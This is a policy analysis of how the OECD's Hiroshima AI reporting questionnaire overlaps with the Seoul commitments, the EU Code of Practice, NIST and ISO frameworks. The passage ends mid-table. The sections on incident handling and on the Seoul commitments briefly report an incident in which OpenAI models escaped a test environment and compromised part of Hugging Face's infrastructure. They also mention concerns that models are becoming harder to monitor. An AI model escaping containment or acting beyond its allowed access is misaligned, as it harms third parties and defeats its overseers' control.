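# How the OECD's Hiroshima Reporting Framework relates to the Seoul commitments, the EU Code of Practice, and NIST and ISO standards

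## What is the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, and what does the OECD claim about its fit with other frameworks?

The Hiroshima Reporting Framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations that build or use advanced AI publicly describe how they manage its risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs it on behalf of the G7. The questions follow the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2023 G7 code that lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. An organisation's set of published answers is called a Hiroshima report.

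A large AI developer that fills in the questionnaire usually has similar paperwork for other frameworks. It may have signed the safety pledges of the 2024 Seoul summit, it may fall under the EU's AI Act, and its customers may expect it to follow American or international standards. The OECD has said since the launch that its questionnaire fits with such frameworks. How much this claim means depends on exactly what the OECD has promised, and its wording has changed several times.

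### From the Hiroshima summit to version 2.0

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), describes the package that G7 ministers adopted that December, which contained guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI and a more detailed Code of Conduct for developers. The code's 11 actions include identifying risks, watching for vulnerabilities after release, reporting publicly, securing systems, marking the origin of AI-generated content and working on technical standards (Center for AI and Digital Policy, *Hiroshima AI Process*).

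Under the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society, and tested it with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September 2024. The OECD summarised their reactions in the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Participants liked the coverage but found the form repetitive. Fourteen of the 20 wanted the OECD to merge overlapping questions, twelve wanted clearer instructions, and nine asked what key terms meant, including "advanced AI systems". The definition that Bogen and colleagues attribute to the OECD covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which includes nearly any AI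 system.

Version 1 of the framework was launched on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. At its launch, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised a report under the new version. This group is much more varied, and includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Anthropic and Google were not on the list.

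### What organisations have to answer

The first version had 39 questions under seven themes:

1. how the organisation finds and assesses risks
2. how it manages those risks and keeps its systems and data secure
3. what it publishes about its advanced AI systems
4. who is in charge of AI risk internally, and how staff handle incidents
5. how users can tell that they are dealing with AI or its output
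6. what research it does or pays for on safety and on risks to society
7. what it does to spread the benefits of AI and public understanding of it

Most of the framework was open text with no page limit. A company could write about one model, its policies as a whole, or both. Bogen and colleagues found that this freedom let very different organisations take part but made their reports hard to compare. They recommended a mix of structured and open questions, with separate guidance for each kind of organisation.

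The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven themes and has 31 numbered questions. Most of these have lettered follow-ups, so the fall from 39 questions to 31 is a poor measure of how much shorter the form has become. Respondents first say whether they are model developers (who build and train models), application developers (who build products on top of models) or deployers (who put those products to use). They may tick more than one role. Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. For example, it recommends Question 18, on the sources of training data, only for model developers. But about two-thirds of the questions are recommended for all three roles, so the questions differ less by role than the OECD's announcement might suggest.

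The framework combines tick-boxes with free text. In question 1, an organisation ticks options to show how it classifies AI risks, for instance that it keeps its own list of risk types, or that it requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In question 1A, it explains in its own words at what point it would consider a severe risk "unreasonable" unless adequately mitigated. Readers can therefore count how many organisations report a practice and also see how each one carries it out. OECD staff point to this advantage in *Inside AI risk management*, a blog post of November 2026.

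The OECD also added questions on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy or use tools. In question 14, organisations state whether they develop or deploy agents. Those that do then tick the controls they apply, such as limits on what an agent may access, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of what the agent did. They can also tick "Not currently implemented". Agents also appear elsewhere in the framework, including in question 2, which has a box for organisations that assess the risks of several agents interacting. According to the OECD's December 2026 post *Governing agentic AI*, asking about these controls directly gives readers a structured basis for comparing organisations.

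The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that completing the form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily the company can get the information and how much internal coordination the answers need. The form has an optional field for companies to estimate the staff time and annual expense of their compliance work.

### What the OECD does with a report

Before publishing a report, the OECD checks that the organisation is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. It also checks that the organisation has answered every question and that the links it supplies work. The OECD then publishes the full report on its website. It may ask for supporting information that stays private, but the OECD states in its rules that its secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance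 of submissions". Organisations attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge.

An organisation that commits to the Code of Conduct and completes the form appears on the OECD's site with its name and logo. The OECD says this listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation that has not reported for over a year, which is firmer than the wording in the press releases, where organisations are "invited to update". It can also remove one that acted inconsistently with its report or knowingly gave false information. Because the secretariat does not examine the substance of reports, someone outside it, such as a journalist or a former employee, would presumably have to raise such a case.

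### The four other frameworks

The Seoul commitments, officially the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are voluntary promises that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other developers made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to define the severe risks they anticipate and when they might choose not to deploy a model (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Each signatory publishes its own safety framework, which doesn't need a regulator's approval. The framework states which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

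The EU Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties are legally binding, and the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Under the code, providers of the most advanced models must write a safety framework, mainly for the AI Office, that covers, among other things, who in the company is responsible for which risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this requirement in detail.

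The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. Organisations adopt as much of it as they find useful. They do not have to submit a report, so the framework's readers are mostly the people who run risk management inside the organisation.

ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Companies adopt it by choice or because a customer requires it. Outside auditors review a company's internal records and can certify the company, but customers usually see only the certificate.

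### How the OECD and the G7 have worded the claim

The claim that the framework is compatible with others began as a plan to compare them. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (October 2024) listed "Mapping existing AI reporting frameworks to prevent duplication" among the next steps for the draft questionnaire. A mapping is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. The G7 planned to use it to find questions it could streamline, but did not name the frameworks it would compare.

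According to the full findings from the pilot, released that December, six participants had asked for better alignment with other voluntary schemes, such as the Seoul commitments and a set of pledges that AI companies had made to the White House. The G7 said it would consider the feedback, but its December text makes no further mention of a mapping. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had direct experience of both the Seoul and Hiroshima schemes, since they had signed the Seoul commitments and, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, sat on the task force that advised on the Hiroshima questionnaire.

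By the launch in February 2025, the OECD was presenting the plan as a purpose of the framework. Its press release said that it was aligning the questionnaire with "multiple risk management systems, including the Hiroshima Code of Conduct", to promote interoperability, meaning that organisations can use work done for one framework in another. The only system the OECD named was the code that the questionnaire exists to monitor, so companies cannot tell from the press release how well the questionnaire fits any other framework.

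Other OECD pages made stronger claims. The OECD wrote on its information page for version 1 that the framework "interoperates with similar initiatives", again without naming a risk management framework. *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, an OECD blog post about the launch, says the framework "reduces redundancy in reporting requirements". This is the plainest version of the claim that the questionnaire saves work, but the post carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views.

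When version 2.0 came out, the OECD repeated its claim about multiple risk management systems in the press release. In a longer article the next day, it wrote of alignment with "other widely used risk management approaches and voluntary commitments". The mention of voluntary commitments was new. It would cover the Seoul commitments, though the OECD did not say so, but it could equally refer to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a later set of company pledges that the new questionnaire cites. The OECD now uses more cautious wording on its information page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where "aligns" has replaced "interoperates" and the only document named as an example is the OECD's own guidance on due diligence.

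Only the version 2.0 questionnaire itself mentions all four frameworks by name. In question 1, a company can say that it follows an outside framework in classifying risks, and the examples given are the EU Code of Practice, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The same three are options in question 5A. The Seoul commitments appear only in a footnote to question 1A, as an example of thresholds that depend on a model's capabilities. Question 25, on standards for risk management and governance, lists ISO and NIST as options but not the EU code.

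The OECD lists the other frameworks by name, but for four of them it does not show which clauses correspond to which of its questions. A company can tick the ISO/IEC 42001 box without learning which of its audit records would answer, for example, question 21 on governance. The OECD was more exact about the New Delhi pledges, where notes to questions 2 and 20 give the number of the commitment that each item reflects.

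A search turned up no published version of the mapping that the G7 announced in 2024. The OECD may well have made one and used it internally when it revised the questions. But in January 2026 Bogen and colleagues asked for a deeper analysis of how the questionnaire fits with existing governance mechanisms, which suggests that outsiders did not have one. There is a detailed comparison with the EU rules, but a French non-profit, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), carried it out. Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter explain this in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 blog post with the same disclaimer about official views.

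### Three senses of interoperability

"Interoperability" can mean different things. Two frameworks may share terms and topics, so that a company's risk team recognises the questions and can use the same vocabulary for both. They may allow reuse of evidence, so that a test result or policy document prepared for one can also be used to answer a question in the other. Or the body in charge of one framework may formally accept a report written for the other in place of its own. *PAI Policy Alignment* (2024), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, describes a similar idea called "mutual recognition", which becomes possible when institutions are highly aligned.

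The OECD's wording clearly supports the claim that the framework shares terms and topics with other frameworks. "Aligns with" means little more than this, and the tick-boxes in version 2.0 support this reading.

The claim that companies can reuse evidence is less well supported, but still reasonable. The stated purpose of the mapping was to prevent duplication, which would make little sense unless companies could use the same material twice. The OECD also accepts links to existing documents. But its official statements do not say which documents would answer which questions, and the more definite assurances come from blog posts. Ségerie and Salter, for example, write that evidence prepared for the EU rules can serve as a base for a Hiroshima report. This covers reuse only from a demanding legal regime to a voluntary questionnaire. A company that starts with the questionnaire could find that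 its answers cover much less of what the AI Office wants.

The OECD and G7 do not promise formal acceptance in any of these statements. Business at OECD, the group that represents companies there, came close to the idea in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). It praised the questionnaire as a common format and added that it supports efforts towards "regulatory interoperability", but did not say that the questionnaire achieves this. The OECD could not grant formal acceptance alone, because the AI Office decides what it will accept and auditors decide what earns an ISO certificate. Either would also have to rely on answers whose substance the OECD has not checked.

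## How much does a Hiroshima report overlap with the EU Code of Practice?

A company that follows the EU Code of Practice already writes down much of what the OECD asks about. It writes most of this for the AI Office, often separately for each model, and the law behind the Code allows for fines. A Hiroshima report is a lighter document for the general public. It is therefore fairly easy to turn the EU paperwork into a Hiroshima report, but much harder to do the reverse.

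### What signatories of the Code have to do

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the danger that the most capable models could cause harm on a very large scale.

Under the transparency chapter, a company completes a standard form for each model before putting it on the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the model's architecture and size, training method, data sources, and the energy and computing power used. The company keeps the form for at least ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. Businesses that build on the model should normally get the information they need within 14 days. Publication is optional.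 Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The copyright chapter requires a single copyright policy for all of a company's models. The company may collect from the web only what it can lawfully access. Its crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, must obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner says what they should not collect, and must avoid sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. The company must also take technical steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works, and give rights holders a way to complain. A company that does all this could still lose a copyright case, because the courts decide what the law requires.

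The safety and security chapter takes the most work. A provider first writes a safety framework that sorts risks into measurable tiers. It must include at least one tier that its models have not yet reached, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The provider gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and reviews the framework at least once a year.

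Before releasing a model, the provider also sends the AI Office a report on it. The report describes how the provider identified, analysed and addressed the risks, how the model behaves and what outside evaluators found. The provider must report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on their severity, for example two days when an incident affects critical infrastructure.

The public sees much less of this. Providers publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where publication would help reduce risks. They don't have to publish these summaries for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one.

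### What the Commission has enforced so far

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model released on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that fines for model providers were also on hold.

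Both restrictions ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model, have it withdrawn from the market and fine the provider.

The Commission's known actions so far are requests for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a press report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

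The same newsletter covers an open letter to EU leaders from CeSIA and two other civil society groups. The groups want the Commission to follow up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that it had not yet taken these steps. They also complain that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations. The AI Office has strong formal powers, but outsiders can't yet tell how closely it checks what companies send.

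### What the 80% figure means

In June 2026 CeSIA compared the version 2.0 questionnaire with the AI Act and the Code. Ségerie and Salter report in their OECD blog post that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those show "strong or partial alignment". That is about 46% of all questions (0.80 × 0.58). That leaves roughly 34% that touch on a topic in the EU rules but align weakly or not at all. The remaining 20% concern matters outside the EU rules.

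CeSIA does not seem to have published the mapping. A search turned up only this summary, which does not explain what CeSIA counted as a question or how it decided that one was strongly or partly aligned. If it had counted the 31 numbered questions, 80% would be about 25, and 58% of 25 is 14.5, which is not a whole number. CeSIA may therefore have counted the lettered follow-ups separately.

More importantly, the 46% figure combines questions with "partial" and "strong" alignment. A company might be able to answer a strongly aligned question by copying a paragraph from its EU file, but might have to write half the answer to a partly aligned one from scratch. Readers cannot tell which type makes up most of the 46%, so the figure is a poor guide to how much work a company would save.

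CeSIA also compared the questionnaire with the whole EU regime, which is much wider than the Code. For example, question 27 asks about watermarks and labels for AI-generated content. The AI Act regulates this in its own article, separately from the Code's three chapters. The overlap with the Code alone is therefore probably smaller than 80%.

Finally, the percentages measure how much of the questionnaire the Code covers. Suppose the OECD had asked only, "Do you have a safety framework?" The Code covers that topic, so the questionnaire would score 100%, but a company's answer would meet almost none of the Code's requirements. To find out how much of the Code a Hiroshima report would satisfy, someone would have to check the report against each of the Code's measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for companies'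 existing practices, but a search turned up no equivalent for Hiroshima reports.

### Reusing the evidence

Ségerie and Salter present a Hiroshima report as a complement to EU regulation and do not claim that it would satisfy the Code. They say a signatory that reuses its EU evidence can show its practices to a wider audience and compare them with those of its peers.

The governance questions support their argument. Under the Code, a provider of a model with systemic risk must assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's analysis lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. In question 21 of the OECD questionnaire, an organisation ticks which bodies are involved in managing AI risk, such as the board or a committee, and explains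 who advises, who decides and who is ultimately accountable. A company that has already met the Code's requirements could write this answer in a few minutes.

A company that reuses its Code paperwork for a Hiroshima report would still have to edit it. The AI Office gets an unredacted safety framework, which may describe security measures or unreleased models, while everything in a Hiroshima report is public. Only companies that provide general-purpose models would save work this way, since a company that only uses other firms' models would have no Code paperwork to reuse.

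A company that starts with the Hiroshima report gets much less help with the Code. The report would probably help most on copyright, where many of the tick-boxes in question 9 resemble the Code's measures, such as keeping a copyright policy, respecting robots.txt, avoiding piracy sites and giving rights holders a point of contact. But the Code requires an actual policy, and a tick only shows that the company says it has one.

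The legal background also differs. Two of the boxes in question 9 describe AI training as "non-consumptive" and data preparation as "transformative". Both terms are used in American arguments about fair use, and neither box has a counterpart in the Code. EU law requires a company to get permission to use protected work unless an exception applies, so ticking these boxes would not help it with the AI Office.

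The gap is wider on risk thresholds. A company with no formal thresholds may answer question 1A by describing its general policies. The OECD would treat that as a complete answer, but the Code would still require the company to define measurable risk tiers, add safety margins and forecast when its models will reach the next tier.

A Hiroshima report contains almost nothing that a company could reuse in the Code's model documentation. The Code's form includes the energy each model used, while question 29 of the Hiroshima framework only asks whether an organisation pursues research or investment related to environmental considerations. In question 18, a company ticks how it provides information about its training data, such as through public documentation or reports to regulators. It does not have to describe the data, though it may link to a page that does.

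### One example: handling incidents

Both frameworks cover incidents at some length. In version 1 of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, a company could answer yes or no on whether it used incident reports to help identify risks. Version 2.0 goes much further:

- In question 2B, the company explains how incident reports, including those from other organisations, lead it to update its risk assessments and take corrective action.
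- Question 3 and its follow-ups are about channels for reporting risks and incidents. The company marks which of twelve kinds of people and bodies can use them, from its own staff to the media, and describes what information it shares.
- In question 13, it ticks whether it monitors systems after release and looks for the root causes of problems.
- In question 23A, it describes how it keeps records of incidents. It may add at what point it tells senior leaders or people outside the company.

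All of these questions are about procedures. None of them requires a company to list the incidents it has had.

Under the Code, by contrast, a provider has to report the incidents themselves. It must track and document each serious incident, tell the authorities by the deadline, update the report as it learns more, and keep it for at least five years. A serious incident or near miss can also require the provider to review its safety framework before the annual review is due.

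In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, though similar ones in future may not be. In a Hiroshima report, OpenAI could still answer every question on incidents truthfully and completely without mentioning this one.

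The main material a company could use for both frameworks is its internal incident procedure, which tells staff whom to alert, how to rate the severity, where to log the event and how to find the cause. A summary of it would answer questions 2B and 23A of the Hiroshima report and much of question 13. The same procedure would help the company meet the Code's deadlines and decide when to review its safety framework. A public reporting channel or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, also serves both frameworks, since the Code counts these among the ways to monitor a model after release. But when reporting a particular incident to the AI Office, the company would have to write a new account of the model involved, the harm done and its response.

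The questionnaire goes further than the EU rules on one point. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, criticises the EU for not requiring developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry, or to let independent experts investigate. The OECD at least asks whether companies share incident reports with others and what they share. A company can answer "No" without penalty, but its answer is public.

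### Readers, detail and penalties

| | Hiroshima report | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Anyone who visits the OECD's website | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public |
| What it describes | The organisation as a whole | Each model, plus a company-wide copyright policy and safety framework |
| Level of detail | Tick-boxes and short descriptions of practices | Technical data, test results and accounts of incidents |
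| Timing | Once a year | Before each release, with updates when risks change and incident reports within days |
| Heaviest penalty | Removal from the OECD's list | Fines or removal of the model from the EU market, under the AI Act |

The second row matters most to anyone who wants to use a Hiroshima report as evidence. A company that ticks "Independent third-party red teaming" in question 2 does not have to say which of its models were tested. In question 15A, it ticks what its public documentation includes "for any of your AI products", so one well-documented product is enough to tick the boxes. An AI Office official would learn little from either answer about whether a particular model is safe to release.

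The timing is slightly more flexible than the table suggests. The OECD's rules allow it to ask for additional submissions between annual reports and to remove an organisation that does not respond in time. It could ask for a submission after a major incident, but it doesn't have to.

### Does a Hiroshima report count for anything in EU law?

A Hiroshima report appears to have no formal status under the Code. A search turned up no statement from the AI Office that it would accept a Hiroshima report in place of any document the Code requires.

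Even the Code has limited legal status. As the European Parliament note explains, only harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has requested and officially published, create a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It instead points providers to the Code as a practical tool comparable to such standards. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission also told companies that following the Code would bring a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance.

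Companies that publish a Hiroshima report have no similar promise. The closest thing to official encouragement is *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a community post on one of the European Commission's platforms. It recommends the questionnaire as a way to show accountability "beyond minimum compliance" and mentions no legal benefit.

A Hiroshima report could still play a small part in an EU case. Providers that do not sign the Code may show by other appropriate means that they comply with the Act, and nothing obvious stops them from including a Hiroshima report. Without evidence on individual models, it would probably not help much. The report might be more useful to the AI Office for checking a company's other statements. If a company said in its public Hiroshima report that outside experts test its models, but mentioned no such tests in its confidential model report, officials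 would have a good reason to ask why.

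## How does it compare with the Seoul commitments, the NIST framework and ISO standards?

The Hiroshima questionnaire and the Seoul commitments overlap most on ordinary good practice, such as testing and securing models, and least on the central Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control. The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 match the questionnaire well on governance and risk assessment but barely cover its last three themes.

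### What the Seoul signatories promised

AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies that agreed to the commitments at the start. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same name. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the AI summit in France that month. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

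In the opening paragraphs, the companies also affirm current best practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), sharing information, guarding against hackers and disloyal staff, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The OECD has a question on almost all of these practices.

Eight numbered commitments follow, and here the match is much patchier:

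| Seoul commitment | Closest Hiroshima questions | What the questions leave out |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | 2, 2A, 7 | Results for any particular model |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close models are to them | 1, 1A | The thresholds themselves, and how close any model is |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | 1A, 7A, 11 | Whether the safeguards are strong enough for each threshold |
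| IV. Say what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and do not develop or deploy it if safeguards cannot keep the risk below | 2A | Whether the company would stop |
| V. Keep getting better at all of this | 5, 28 | Whether thresholds and safeguards have improved |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | 21, 21A, 22 | Resources |
| VII. Be open about implementation, and tell trusted bodies such as governments more in private | 15, 16 | Whether the company followed its own safety framework |
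| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it | 2, 6, 16 | Who, if anyone, checks adherence |

The most important gap is on commitment IV, in which the Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Question 2A covers only deployment. A company describes who can approve a deployment, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place, so a good answer could show that someone has the power to block a release. But models can do harm well before release, as OpenAI's did when they escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

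The Seoul text has no reporting template. Companies must provide "public transparency" on how they implement the commitments, but they choose the format and the timing. The text also names no organisation to collect or compare what they publish.

### Does any question require a company to state a threshold?

No question does, although the OECD has moved closer to it. In version 1, the OECD asked how organisations defined or classified risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and did not mention thresholds. In question 1A of version 2.0, it borrows almost word for word from the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". The OECD repeats "unless adequately mitigated" and replaces "intolerable" with "unreasonable".

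The change in what companies must do matters more than the change of adjective. Under the Seoul commitments, a company must set out its thresholds, explain how it chose them and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. In question 1A, the examples are optional. The thresholds are in effect optional too, because a company without any can describe its general policies instead.

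Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon until specific safeguards are in place. Another writes that a senior committee reviews severe risks case by case. Both have answered question 1A, but outsiders could test a model only against the first answer.

The tick-box on dangerous capabilities in question 1 does not fill this gap, so readers may still have to look for a company's safety framework to learn its thresholds.

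There is a reasonable case for allowing deployers this looseness. A hospital software firm or a transport operator doesn't build frontier models and has little use for a threshold on biological weapons. The OECD says in its footnote to 1A that such organisations might use thresholds based on the severity of harm, and points to the NIST AI RMF and ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. But the OECD could have kept that flexibility for deployers and still asked model developers to state their thresholds.

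### What OpenAI's Hiroshima report adds to its safety framework

OpenAI published its first Hiroshima report on 15 April 2025. The second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated the same day. It focuses on three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels for each. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

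In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer on risk classification summarises the rules for these levels without defining them. A "High" model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI also writes that it judges a wider set of risks, including legal and reputational ones, against "defined risk thresholds" that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it does not give those thresholds.

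The Hiroshima report is more useful on subjects outside the three areas. OpenAI describes how it handles copyright, personal data, child safety and elections, and gives some detail on testing. More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before its launch. Much of this was already public, and OpenAI links to the original pages. The report is a convenient overview of the company's practices, but the Preparedness Framework is a better source on when OpenAI would hold back a model.

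Anthropic wrote much less. Most answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refer to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. The hub lists the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the Seoul commitments side by side as commitments related to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was therefore already using the same evidence for both schemes, but this makes its Hiroshima report little more than an index to the hub.

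Both companies answered version 1, which had no question on thresholds, so these reports are a poor guide to how the companies would answer question 1A. According to the OECD's list of submissions, both published new reports in October 2026.

### How safety frameworks link Seoul to Brussels

A developer's safety framework is the document most likely to be useful under both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice. The best evidence is a 2025 study by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, who searched the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies, including their safety frameworks, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

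This suggests that much of what the EU was asking for already had a precedent in the industry. But a relevant passage may cover only part of a measure, and Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether any company would comply. The final Code has since replaced the draft they used, so anyone relying on a particular match would need to check it against the final text.

OpenAI has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties, including those under the AI Act. OpenAI says it overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework also does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Other companies may work differently, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which grew out of voluntary practice, was evidently not enough for regulators.

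The quality of the frameworks varies too. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is fairly specific about what it covers, with an appendix of capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 developers' frameworks, found the field weak overall. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The study also found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

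Companies' commitments to pause are under particular pressure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found in an early comparison of three companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) was urging Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause that version 3.0 of its policy had weakened. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, also recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

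### Could the questionnaire become Seoul's reporting channel?

The Seoul commitments came without a reporting system, and the OECD's questionnaire is an obvious candidate for one. A search found no published proposal to use it this way, and the closest thing to an official link is the footnote to question 1A. The idea has some merit, though, because companies would answer the same questions every year in one public place, which would make vague or missing answers easier to spot. The OECD already has the website and procedures, and several Seoul signatories use them.

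The present questions would not be enough, however. A company can complete the whole form without saying whether any of its models reached a threshold that year. It can explain in its answer to question 21A how often it reviews its policies without mentioning that it has just dropped a promise. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to be open about changes in their approach and to give their reasons. A Seoul report should therefore explain changes such as Anthropic's revision of its pause commitments.

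The OECD could fix much of this by adding a few questions for frontier developers. It could ask what their thresholds are, whether a model has reached one in the past year, what they did about it, and what they have changed in their safety frameworks and why. It already marks which questions it recommends for model developers, so a school or a transport company could skip the new ones.

The lack of verification would be harder to fix. The OECD does not check the answers, so a company that had broken a Seoul commitment could leave that out of its report. The OECD also states in its disclaimer that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". The public form cannot include the more sensitive information that signatories agreed to share with governments. For now, a Hiroshima report can help readers find a company's Seoul documents, but it can't show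 whether the company has kept its commitments.

### Where the NIST and ISO frameworks fit

Safety frameworks and general risk management standards partly overlap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the two to find gaps and conflicts, and recommends what future standards on frontier AI should include. The Hiroshima questionnaire falls somewhere between safety frameworks and general standards because it covers frontier risks but is open to organisations of every kind.

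NIST divides its framework into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and staff, and "map" covers working out what a system is for and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers deciding which to deal with and how. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 instead set out how to run a management system, from leadership and planning to regular evaluation and improvement, and an annex lists more specific controls.

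NIST publishes a mapping between the two, which Microsoft supplied and which uses the final draft of the ISO standard. The items in this NIST document fit the seven Hiroshima themes roughly as follows:

| Hiroshima theme | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding and assessing risks | Map, measure | Risk and impact assessment |
| 2. Managing risks and security | Manage, plus measure items on security and privacy | Risk treatment, data quality |
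| 3. Publishing information | Partly covered: documenting a system's limits, communicating its impacts | Partly covered: information for users and other interested parties |
| 4. Governance and incidents | Govern | Leadership, roles, competence, communication of incidents |
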